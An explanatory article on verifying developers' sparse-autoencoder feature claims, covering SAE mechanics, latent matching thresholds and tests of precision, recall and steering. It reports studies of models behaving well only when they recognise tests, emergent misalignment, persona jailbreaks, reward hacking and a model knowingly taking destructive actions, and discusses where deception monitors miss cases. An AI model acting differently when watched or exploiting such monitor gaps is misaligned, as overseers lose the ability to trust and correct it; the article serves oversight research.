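# Checking a Developer's Feature Claim by Training a Second Sparse Dictionary

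## Sparse dictionaries and the reviewer's problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called its dictionary. People then look at the texts on which each direction is active and give it a label, such as "French text" or "apostrophes". SAEs are used in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks represent things and compute with them.

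Some of these labels bear on safety. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported directions inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, that they associated with deception, power-seeking and bias, though they warned against reading too much into the mere existence of such a direction. Suppose a developer bases a safety claim on one of these directions, for example that the model has a deception feature and the developer monitors it. An outside reviewer may not want to take this on trust, because the developer chose the dictionary's size and training text, picked one direction out of perhaps millions, and wrote the label. A reviewer with access to the model's activity can train a second dictionary and look for the feature there.

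Two dictionaries trained on the same model agree only in part, even when both are good by the usual measures. If a reviewer trains a second dictionary and doesn't find the developer's feature, the feature may be missing from the model or only from that dictionary. It is also unclear how much finding the feature would prove. Most of the published evidence on this problem comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download.

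### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which its layers transform in sequence. The vector at a chosen point in the network is the token's activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied small open models, including Pythia-70M. In that model, the activation vector has 512 entries at the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

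SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and that a token's vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which predate modern language models. In these, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There are probably exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes experiments in which days, months and years appear as circles in a plane, which no single direction captures, although that interpretation is contested.

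A vector of 512 entries has room for only 512 concepts if their directions must all be perpendicular, and a language model presumably has to represent many more. It can do so if the directions are only almost perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Between random directions in D dimensions it is typically of the order of 1/√D, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes, so about 0.04 for D = 512. The number of directions that can all be perpendicular to each other within a fixed small tolerance grows exponentially with D. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions in this way, it is called superposition.

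Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed superposition in very small networks. They trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and varied how often the features were present. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times in five), it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

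The drawback is interference between features. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. Levine (2026) calculates in *Math for AI safety* that if two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the second adds 0.31. The error is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues add that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

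Levine reviews a result from compressed sensing that if at most s of m possible features are active, roughly s log(m/s) dimensions are enough to recover their strengths exactly. But the result applies only when the features' directions are known, and nobody knows them in a trained language model. An SAE has to learn both the directions and the strengths from activations alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

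Write x for the activation vector of one token. The SAE has m units, its latents. Latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ, and the SAE computes

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i .$$

The first equation is the encoder. It takes the dot product of x with the encoder vector, adds the bias, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers by zero. The result zᵢ is the latent's activation, and the latent fires on this token if zᵢ is above zero. The second equation is the decoder. It adds up the decoder vectors of the latents that fired, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector c, and the total x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts all these numbers over many tokens to make the average of the following loss small:

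$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero. The trainer sets its weight, λ. Decoder vectors usually have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking every zᵢ and stretching every dᵢ to compensate.

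A made-up dictionary of four latents in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. A token from a French contract has activation x = (2.6, 0.8), every bias is −0.1, and c is zero.

| Latent | Label | Decoder vector | Encoder vector | Encoder vector · x | Activation z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French text | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | legal text | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
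| 3 | source code | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −2.6 | 0 |
| 4 | numerals | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | −0.8 | 0 |

Two latents fire. The reconstruction is 1.9 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.44, 0.72), and its squared error relative to x is 0.032.

Latent 1 has different encoder and decoder vectors because its direction overlaps with that of latent 2 (their cosine is 0.6). Projecting x onto (1, 0) would give 2.6, which includes some of the legal part as well as the French part. The encoder vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to latent 2's direction, so it excludes the legal part and gives 2.0. Cunningham and colleagues used the same vectors for encoding and decoding, while Templeton and colleagues learned them separately.

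The reconstruction is slightly off because the L1 penalty makes the loss lower when activations are slightly too small, even if the right latents fire. With biases of zero, the activations would be 2.0 and 1.0 and the reconstruction would be exact, but at λ = 0.5 the loss would be 1.5, compared with 1.432 with the biases in place.

Later designs mostly change how the active latents are selected. In the original ReLU design with the L1 penalty, the number of active latents depends on the trade-off between the two terms of the loss. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest encoder outputs on each token. BatchTopK selects the largest outputs across a whole batch, which fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets individual tokens use more or fewer. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, below which its output is zero, and penalises the number of active latents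 instead of the sum of their activations. The choice of design can affect which latents a reviewer sees. For example, a TopK version of the toy dictionary with k = 1 would keep the French latent on this token and lose the legal one.

The developer training an SAE chooses its width m, the number of latents, and sets its L0, the average number of latents active per token, either directly or through the penalty. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. Each had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 for the widest SAE. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the dictionary missed up to 35%, and no search through the latents would find anything in that part.

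Many latents in a wide dictionary never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. They found about 2% dead at the smallest width, 35% at the middle one and 65% at the largest, which left roughly 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Training tricks greatly reduce the dead share. Shi and colleagues cite a TopK recipe that held it to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Without the recipe, up to 90% of latents can be dead at large widths. Even the number of live latents doesn't measure how many concepts the model has, because whoever trains the dictionary chooses its width, and a wider dictionary contains partly different latents. The release notes of Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, likewise say that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million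 features.

The last setting is the seed, the number that fixes the dictionary's random starting weights. Two training runs that differ only in the seed produce partly different latents, even though the seed doesn't affect what the model represents.

### Latents and features

The literature uses "feature" for two things, and a reviewer has to keep them apart. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use "latent" for a learned encoder-decoder pair in one SAE, and "feature" for a property of the model's representations or behavior that such a pair may capture. Shi and colleagues also avoid calling latents features, because whether they are the model's features is what one is trying to establish. Templeton and colleagues, like many developers, call the SAE's units "features". Under that usage, "we found a deception feature" can mean only that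 one latent in one dictionary fires on text about deception, which the developer can establish by looking at the text it fires on. A safety claim needs the stronger reading, that the model itself represents deception in a way that does not depend on the dictionary.

The stronger reading is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property of the input that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The first is far too broad, and the second excludes concepts that a model has but people lack. They leaned towards the third, while admitting that it is slightly circular. A reviewer with one fixed model cannot apply it.

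The two notions also differ in practice. Cunningham and colleagues examined a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's prediction that an "s" comes next. This is clearly an apostrophe latent, but it does not fire on all apostrophes, and the same search found two more latents, one for contractions like "I'll" and one for contractions like "don't". The dictionary alone does not settle whether the model has one apostrophe feature or three narrower ones. A single latent can also merge two features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training text, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

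Early work suggested that the gap might close. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic extracted interpretable latents from a one-layer language model, and Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a dictionary with an entry for every one of the network's "ground truth" features. Some researchers hoped that such a complete list would eventually let them verify, for example, that a model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this hope seems to assume that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it.

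### Why latent numbers cannot be compared

Even if that presupposition held, the reviewer could not simply look up the developer's latent by its number, because the reconstruction is a sum and its terms can come in any order. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a shuffled SAE. Reordering a trained SAE's encoder vectors, and its decoder vectors to match, produces an SAE that computes exactly the same function with the same latents, although its weights may look very different.

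Comparing latents by number can badly understate how similar two dictionaries are. Suppose we list the toy dictionary's latents in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, so that the two versions differ only in order. If we compare their decoder vectors position by position, the cosines are −1, 0.6, 0 and −0.8, with an average of −0.3.

Training does not put latents in a natural order either. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic data built from 100 known directions, some much more frequent than others, and paired each latent with a true direction. For ordinary SAEs, the rank correlation between a latent's number and its direction's frequency rank averaged 0.016 over ten seeds, where 1 is perfect order and 0 is none. They got a meaningful order only with an SAE variant designed to produce one.

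So the reviewer has to search the whole second dictionary for a counterpart to the developer's latent. This requires a measure of similarity and a threshold for how similar two latents must be to count as a match. Suvorikova and colleagues list measures based on decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the model's output and natural-language explanations, and they warn that these can give different results for the same pair of latents.

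## What developers claim about features, and what can be tested without a second dictionary

Before searching a second dictionary, a reviewer has to establish what the developer claimed and which parts of the claim a search could test. A research paper from OpenAI and a system card from Anthropic, both from 2025, contain detailed public examples of such claims. A system card is a report on a model's capabilities and safety that the developer publishes alongside the model.

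### OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. A model fine-tuned only on insecure code, or on bad advice about car maintenance, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o.

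They trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token, on activations from the middle layer of the base model (GPT-4o before its training as a chat assistant). They then ran this SAE on the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts had risen. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000 latents by adding a multiple of its decoder vector to the activations at every token. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tuned the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and they kept ten.

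The strongest of the ten is the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its vector makes the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppresses misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main comparison. The activation rose when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test at that level. Wang and colleagues therefore propose using features like this one as an early warning system, which is a safety claim a reviewer might want to check.

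They support the label in several ways. The web texts on which the latent fires most strongly are mostly quotations from morally questionable characters, such as airmen joking about their wartime raids. In chat data it fires on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It fires most on "persona jailbreaks", which tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguished these from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

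Wang and colleagues give the SAE's width, sparsity, learning rate and number of training tokens (136 billion), but not its seed. They say their code release contains the evaluation prompts, graders and dataset-generation code, but don't mention the SAE or the latent's vector. They call the latent #10, but that is its rank by increase in activation, so it would not help anyone find the latent in the dictionary.

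Other models provide some indirect support. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) made a similar before-and-after comparison on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning amplified features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and steering aligned models with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. This makes it more plausible that GPT-4o has similar features, but it can't confirm one named latent in GPT-4o, because the models and dictionaries are different.

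### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might behave well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how Anthropic investigated this with an SAE trained on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during post-training. Anthropic compared an early snapshot with the final model and looked for features whose activation had risen most on tests that tempt the model to misbehave. Four stood out: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

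None of these labels is "evaluation awareness". Anthropic's researchers wrote all four by hand, whereas most other features kept labels from an automated pipeline. Anthropic suspects that the four features have to do with recognising tests, which is a second interpretation added to the labels, and presents this as something to investigate by experiment.

In the main experiment, Anthropic gave the model 100 synthetic scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave. Without intervention, the model said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and took no misaligned actions. Anthropic then steered against each of the four features, six more SAE features and four "contrastive" vectors. A contrastive vector is the difference between the model's activations on two opposed prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Inhibiting any of these vectors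 made the model mention testing less. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% for the most effective vectors, but was 0% or 1–5% for most. Ten random SAE vectors of the same length produced no misaligned actions.

The smaller effects consist of only a few answers. A model with a true misaligned-action rate of 3% would still show none in 100 prompts about one time in twenty, so a vector that produces one or two is hard to distinguish from no steering. The 8–9% result is much more convincing, given the random controls, although it is the highest of 14 vectors. The effect also varied by test, with misaligned actions rising from zero to a few percent on 50 research-sabotage prompts but staying at zero on a financial-crimes test. In longer audits, in which another model leads Claude through a scenario, inhibiting the "fake or suspicious content" feature alone increased several kinds of concerning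 behavior, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features.

Steering shows what happens when someone changes the activations, so Anthropic also examined 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier snapshot. Among responses that did not mention testing, the four features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly.

Anthropic also writes in the card that its analysis of features changing over training "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features", but warns that the experiments are far from airtight. The warning is justified because Anthropic ranked features by how much they changed between two snapshots, so even a highly active deception feature would not have ranked near the top if it was equally active in both.

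The card gives the layer the SAE reads, the index numbers of several features, some texts that activate them and the output tokens they promote. Anthropic's account of the experiments doesn't give the SAE's width, L0, seed or vectors. One index number is 1,016,802, so the SAE presumably has more than a million latents.

### Claims in later system cards

Anthropic repeated the inhibition experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 with somewhat different vectors and tests, and the results were weaker. In automated audits, inhibiting the evaluation-awareness vectors modestly increased misbehavior, but inhibiting random SAE features also increased it, though by less. On tests of deception and sycophancy, random vectors sometimes changed the scores about as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did. Some of a named feature's apparent effect can therefore come simply from disturbing the model.

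The same card describes a "fraud/deception" feature that fires on text about scams, often ones where somebody assumes a false identity. It also fires when a user asks the model to play a human character, including in one completely benign roleplay. Anthropic's benign interpretation is that the model was considering whether the roleplay might be deceptive so it could refuse if so, but Anthropic could not rule out that the model regarded harmless roleplay as deceptive. The label may also be wrong, and the latent may track assumed identities whether or not they deceive anyone.

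Developers continue to make similar claims through 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting evaluation-awareness representations in that model led to modest increases in some misaligned behaviors. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than in tests, or that checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also check in deployment. Mowshowitz writes that this should not be very difficult to test.

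According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, the SAE for that model had features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated pipeline that monitored training transcripts using features for deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and other concepts. The accuracy of a label matters for this use, because a deception feature that misses half of the deception would also fail to flag that half.

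Other claims concern what a model represents about its situation. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". In the summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it claims that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while aware that they are transgressive. To check either claim, a reviewer would need the specific features or vectors behind it, and for Mythos 5 the transcripts as well.

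### Five kinds of claim

Passages like the ones above combine up to five claims, and each needs its own evidence, even though a sentence such as "The model has a deception feature, and it was not active during the test" can sound like one finding.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | GPT-4o has a distinct "toxic persona" direction | The direction turns up in ways that do not depend on one dictionary |
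| Meaning | The direction stands for a toxic persona | It responds to the concept in new examples, and not to similar things |
| Activity | The feature was active while Claude read a particular scenario | Activations on that transcript, compared with ordinary text |
| Causation | Subtracting the vector reduces misalignment | Steering results that random vectors of the same length do not reproduce |
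| Absence | No deception feature became more active in training | A search that would have found such a feature if there were one |

The claim that a feature exists is trivial if taken literally, because every direction in activation space exists, including a random one. The claim is interesting only if "feature" is meant in the stronger sense. A latent in one dictionary supports that stronger claim only to the extent that the dictionary's contents come from the model rather than from chance in the dictionary's training run.

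Developers usually support a claim about a feature's meaning with texts that activate the feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations of each of several features on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations fitted the labels very well. But this procedure samples only texts on which the feature is active, so it measures precision but not recall, and cannot show how often the concept appears without activating the feature.

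A mistake in a feature's label carries over to any claim about the feature's activity in an episode. If "fraud/deception" really tracks assumed identities, then its activity in a transcript doesn't show that the model was thinking about deception. Even if the label is correct, the activity doesn't show why the feature fired. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A deception feature might fire in all three cases, or simply because the user's message is about a liar, so describing the model as "aware" goes beyond what the activation shows.

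A test of a causal claim depends most on its control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that a random control of matching size is mandatory. The Opus 4.5 results show why, since random features reproduced part of the effect. Even a real causal effect does not establish what a feature means. The two explanations for Opus 4.6 start from the same steering result but differ on what the model was using the representation for.

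An absence claim is the hardest to support, because the search could have missed a feature that lies in the part of the activations the SAE fails to reconstruct, belongs to a latent with a misleading label, or ranked too low to be noticed. The claim can mean "no such feature was active in this transcript", which presupposes that somebody has found the feature and can measure it, or "the model has no such feature", which does not.

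### Testing a vector that the developer supplies

If the developer shares the latent's vector and gives the reviewer access to activations, the reviewer can test most of this without training anything large. The reviewer starts by writing new examples, since the developer has already used its own to pick the latent and write the label. The new examples should include near misses, which for the "fraud/deception" feature might be lies told under the speaker's real name and roleplay that deceives nobody.

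The reviewer then runs the model on the examples, takes the activation vector x at the right layer, and computes its dot product with the decoder vector d. This measurement is slightly crude because d·x also picks up other features whose directions overlap with d, as the French direction did with the legal one in the toy dictionary. So it is better to ask for the encoder vector and bias too. For a TopK SAE like OpenAI's, where whether a latent fires depends on all the other latents, the reviewer needs the whole encoder or has to choose a threshold.

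Given a rule for when the latent counts as active, precision is the share of active cases in which the concept is present, and recall is the share of cases with the concept in which the latent is active. In an invented example, a reviewer writes 100 scams that involve a false identity, 100 lies that don't, and 100 harmless roleplays, and the latent is active on 90, 20 and 60 of them. The label "deception" has a precision of 110/170, or 65%, and a recall of 110/200, or 55%. The label "assumed identity" has a precision of 150/170, or 88%, and a recall of 150/200, or 75%, so it describes the latent much better.

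Precision also depends on how common the concept is. An AUROC of 0.96, as for the persona jailbreaks, is compatible with a detector that catches roughly 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. If one prompt in 1,000 is a persona jailbreak, 100,000 prompts contain 100 of them, and the detector flags 90. It also flags 9,990 other prompts, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The published AUROC would still be accurate, but a reviewer told that the developer "monitors" for persona jailbreaks should ask for this calculation on realistic traffic.

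The scores need something to be compared with. One simple baseline is the difference of means,

$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no concept}},$$

which subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. Another is a supervised probe, a small classifier (often logistic regression) that learns from labelled activations which direction best separates the two groups. The reviewer fits both on half of the examples and compares them with the latent on the other half. If the probe finds 95% of the deceptive passages and the latent only 55%, at the same rate of false alarms, then the activations contain information about deception that the latent misses. That would count against using the latent as a monitor, though not against its existence. A latent that does as well as the probe is rather impressive, since SAE training uses no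 labels.

Anthropic's contrastive vectors for Sonnet 4.5 are similar to difference-of-means vectors, and each is based on one pair of prompts. Inhibiting them reduced the model's talk of testing, as did inhibiting the SAE features. Anthropic chose some of its six additional SAE features because their decoder vectors aligned with the contrastive vectors, so the two results are not fully independent. An outside reviewer can avoid this problem by writing the examples before looking at the feature's decoder vector.

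To test causation, the reviewer replaces x by x + αd at every token and measures the behavior for several positive and negative values of α. As a control, the reviewer repeats this with random SAE latents scaled to the same length. The reviewer should fix the strengths in advance as far as possible. Too little steering does nothing and too much produces nonsense, so someone who chooses the strength afterward could pick the one with the most striking result. Anthropic tuned its strengths ad hoc, excluded garbled transcripts, and calls for more systematic methods.

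These tests can seriously undermine a bad claim, but for an absence claim the developer has no vector to supply. The reviewer's closest substitute is to train a probe for the supposedly missing concept. A probe that works would show that the information is in the model's activations, even if no latent in the developer's dictionary carries it.

### What retraining adds

A direction can pass all of the direct tests without being a unit of the model. The difference of means might have good precision and recall on new examples and change behavior when the reviewer steers with it, yet still be a blend of several features that occur together in the examples. A probe has the same problem, because training it to separate two groups produces a direction whether or not that direction is a unit of the model.

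Training a second SAE tests whether the developer's feature appears again when training doesn't target it. The loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, and the run receives no labels, no examples of deception and no copy of the developer's vector. If the new dictionary still contains a latent close to the developer's, both runs learned similar directions without being trained to find them. This is evidence for the existence claim that no test starting from the supplied vector can provide. Its strength depends on how often latents match in general and on how far the two runs share the same biases.

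Training a second dictionary helps only indirectly in checking what a latent means, because a latent can reappear perfectly and still have the wrong label. If the "fraud/deception" latent tracks assumed identities, its counterpart in the second dictionary will probably also fire on harmless roleplay. The reviewer can learn more by labelling the counterpart from its own top texts before seeing the developer's label, but that tests the labelling, and the reviewer could do the same with the original latent.

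Retraining adds even less to claims about activity and causation. The reviewer can measure activity directly with the vector and the transcript, and can test causation by steering with the vector if they have access to the model. Repeating either test with a matched latent adds little, because the latent points in nearly the same direction. Retraining is more useful for checking absence claims, because a second dictionary may contain a latent that the developer's search missed, which the reviewer can then test like any other. Finding no such latent is much weaker evidence than finding one, since both searches may miss the same things.

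It therefore makes sense to run the direct tests first. They take less work, and if the latent fails them, that casts doubt on the developer's claim no matter how often the latent reappears. But if the developer withholds the vector, the reviewer can't run the direct tests and has little information to guide a search through a second dictionary. For the "toxic persona" latent, the reviewer would have to recognise a counterpart among millions of latents using only a handful of published passages, the seven output tokens the original most promotes, and a description of how it behaves.

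## Matching two latents by direction

A reviewer who has the developer's decoder vector can search a second dictionary for a match without running the model on any text. If both SAEs read the same layer of the same model, their decoder vectors are directions in the same space, so the reviewer can compare them directly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) relied on this shared space to move individual latents from one SAE into another without transforming them.

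The search has four steps. The reviewer scales all decoder vectors to length 1, computes cosine similarities, picks a partner for the developer's latent, and accepts the partner as a match if the cosine reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. With vectors of length 1, the cosine between latent i of the developer's dictionary A and latent j of the reviewer's dictionary B is just a dot product:

$$C_{ij} = d_i^{A} \cdot d_j^{B}.$$

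For two dictionaries as wide as the one with the "toxic persona" latent, the full table would hold about 4.4 trillion cosines. But a reviewer looking for one latent needs only one row, and its 2.1 million dot products are trivial to compute.

Some comparisons ignore the sign of the cosine. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses absolute values, so a pair at −0.9 scores the same as a pair at 0.9. This is risky when matching a single named latent, because activations are never negative and latents with opposite decoder vectors therefore push the reconstruction in opposite directions. In the toy dictionary, the French and source-code latents have a cosine of −1, so absolute values would make them a perfect match.

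### Nearest neighbours and the Hungarian algorithm

Suppose each dictionary has three latents, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest cosine in each row. A1 gets B1 (0.82), A2 also gets B1 (0.80), and A3 gets B3 (0.30). This is a many-to-one rule, because several latents in A can have the same partner in B.

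The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total cosine. *PhysSAE* (2026) writes it as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} C_{i,\pi(i)},$$

where π gives each latent in A a different partner in B. Three latents allow six pairings. If A1 keeps B1, the best possible total is 0.82 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 1.32. If A2 gets B1 and A1 gets B2, the total is 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.85, the highest of the six. So A1's partner is B1 under the nearest-neighbour rule and B2 under the Hungarian algorithm.

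At a threshold of 0.7, A1 and A2 have matches under both rules, and A3 is an orphan because its best cosine is 0.30. But if A1 is the latent in the developer's claim, the reviewer still needs to know whether to examine B1 or B2. At a threshold of 0.8, A1 has a match under one rule and is an orphan under the other.

The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2, even though A1 and B1 are each other's nearest neighbours, because A1 loses only 0.07 in the swap while A2 gains 0.60. One-to-one matching makes sense for comparing whole dictionaries, where counting B1 twice would overstate the overlap. It is less well suited to checking one named latent, because that latent's partner then depends on how the other latents are matched. The algorithm also needs the developer's whole dictionary, whereas a nearest-neighbour search needs only one vector from it.

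Paulo and Belrose consider the Hungarian algorithm more principled, but found that the choice made little difference in their SAEs on Pythia-160M. The vast majority of latents had the same cosine under both rules. The exceptions were latents like A1, whose nearest neighbour was already matched to another latent.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studies how reliably individual latents reappear, which is closer to the reviewer's question. It uses the many-to-one rule, which counts a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if any latent there has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. A reviewer could start with this rule and list every latent above the threshold, since a wider dictionary may contain several. If the developer shares the whole dictionary, the reviewer can also search dictionary A for the latent closest to the best candidate. If that latent is not the one in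 the claim, the candidate is probably its counterpart instead.

### Requiring the encoder to agree

So far the comparison has used only decoder vectors. To be conservative, Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. They count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7.

The threshold is needed even when the two pairings agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that both can select the same partner because it is the best one available, even if the cosines are mediocre. In Paulo and Belrose's data, pairs on which the two pairings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the rest, so many agreeing pairs could still have been below 0.7.

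The encoder carries separate information because a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can differ a lot. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports a median cosine of only 0.5 between the two. The same replication found a cluster of very rarely active latents with almost identical encoder vectors but different decoder vectors. Their shared encoder direction reappeared with other seeds, and the replication's author could not interpret it. A reviewer who compared only encoders might therefore match one latent to many others.

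The strict rule can also reject good matches. Suppose that in the example above, the encoder pairing matches A1 to B1 with a cosine of 0.9. The two latents are close by both measures (0.82 for the decoder and 0.9 for the encoder), but the decoder pairing matched A1 to B2, so the rule makes A1 an orphan.

False rejections can also happen because a latent's encoder vector depends on its neighbours. The toy dictionary's French latent needed the encoder vector (1, −0.75) to exclude the legal direction. If a second dictionary had the same French direction but no legal latent, its French encoder vector could be (1, 0). The two French latents would then have a decoder cosine of 1 and an encoder cosine of 0.8. If the cosine between the legal and French directions had been 0.75 instead of 0.6, the encoder cosine would have been 0.66, and the French latent would have failed the test even though its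 direction was the same in both dictionaries.

So the strict rule counts shared latents conservatively, and a latent that passes it is a convincing match. For a latent that fails, the reviewer should check which condition failed, because a decoder cosine of 0.95 with an encoder cosine of 0.65 is a very different result from 0.3 on both.

### Where the threshold of 0.7 comes from

The 0.7 threshold has two main origins in this literature, and neither provides a general argument that pairs of latents above it represent the same feature.

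Paulo and Belrose chose this threshold after looking at their data. The cosines of their matched pairs formed two groups, one of close counterparts and one of more or less unrelated latents. When most pairs are clearly in one group or the other, the exact threshold has little effect on the overall count, but it determines whether a latent between the groups counts as matched.

Leask and colleagues wanted to know which latents in a wider dictionary added information that a narrower one lacked. Working with GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, they added each latent of the wider one to the narrower one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Latents whose best cosine was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, while those above it tended to increase it because the narrower dictionary already represented much the same thing. This supports a threshold of 0.7 for these two dictionaries,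 but the test measures redundancy in reconstruction, not sameness of meaning. For Gemma Scope dictionaries, Leask and colleagues used 0.4, "based on our exploratory analysis". A latent with a best cosine of 0.55 would therefore count as matched under the Gemma Scope threshold but not under the GPT-2 one.

Later work has mostly reused the threshold from earlier papers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* takes 0.7 from Leask and colleagues, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes it from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applies 0.7 to a dictionary of just 15 latents, following Paulo and Belrose, who chose it for a dictionary of 32,768. This repeated use isn't independent evidence for the threshold, though it may well be reasonable in all these cases.

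Using a common threshold makes studies easier to compare, but it also creates borderline cases. Research on averages can exclude these. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, calls a latent stable if it has a match in every other run and unstable if it has none, and leaves out latents that match in only some runs. A reviewer can't leave them out, because the latent in the developer's claim might be one of them.

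One remedy is to use several thresholds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) counts near-duplicate latents within one dictionary at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, because the count is sensitive to the threshold. For one named latent, the reviewer can report the best candidate's cosine along with a threshold fixed before the search. A reported cosine of 0.68, for example, gives the reader much more information than "no match".

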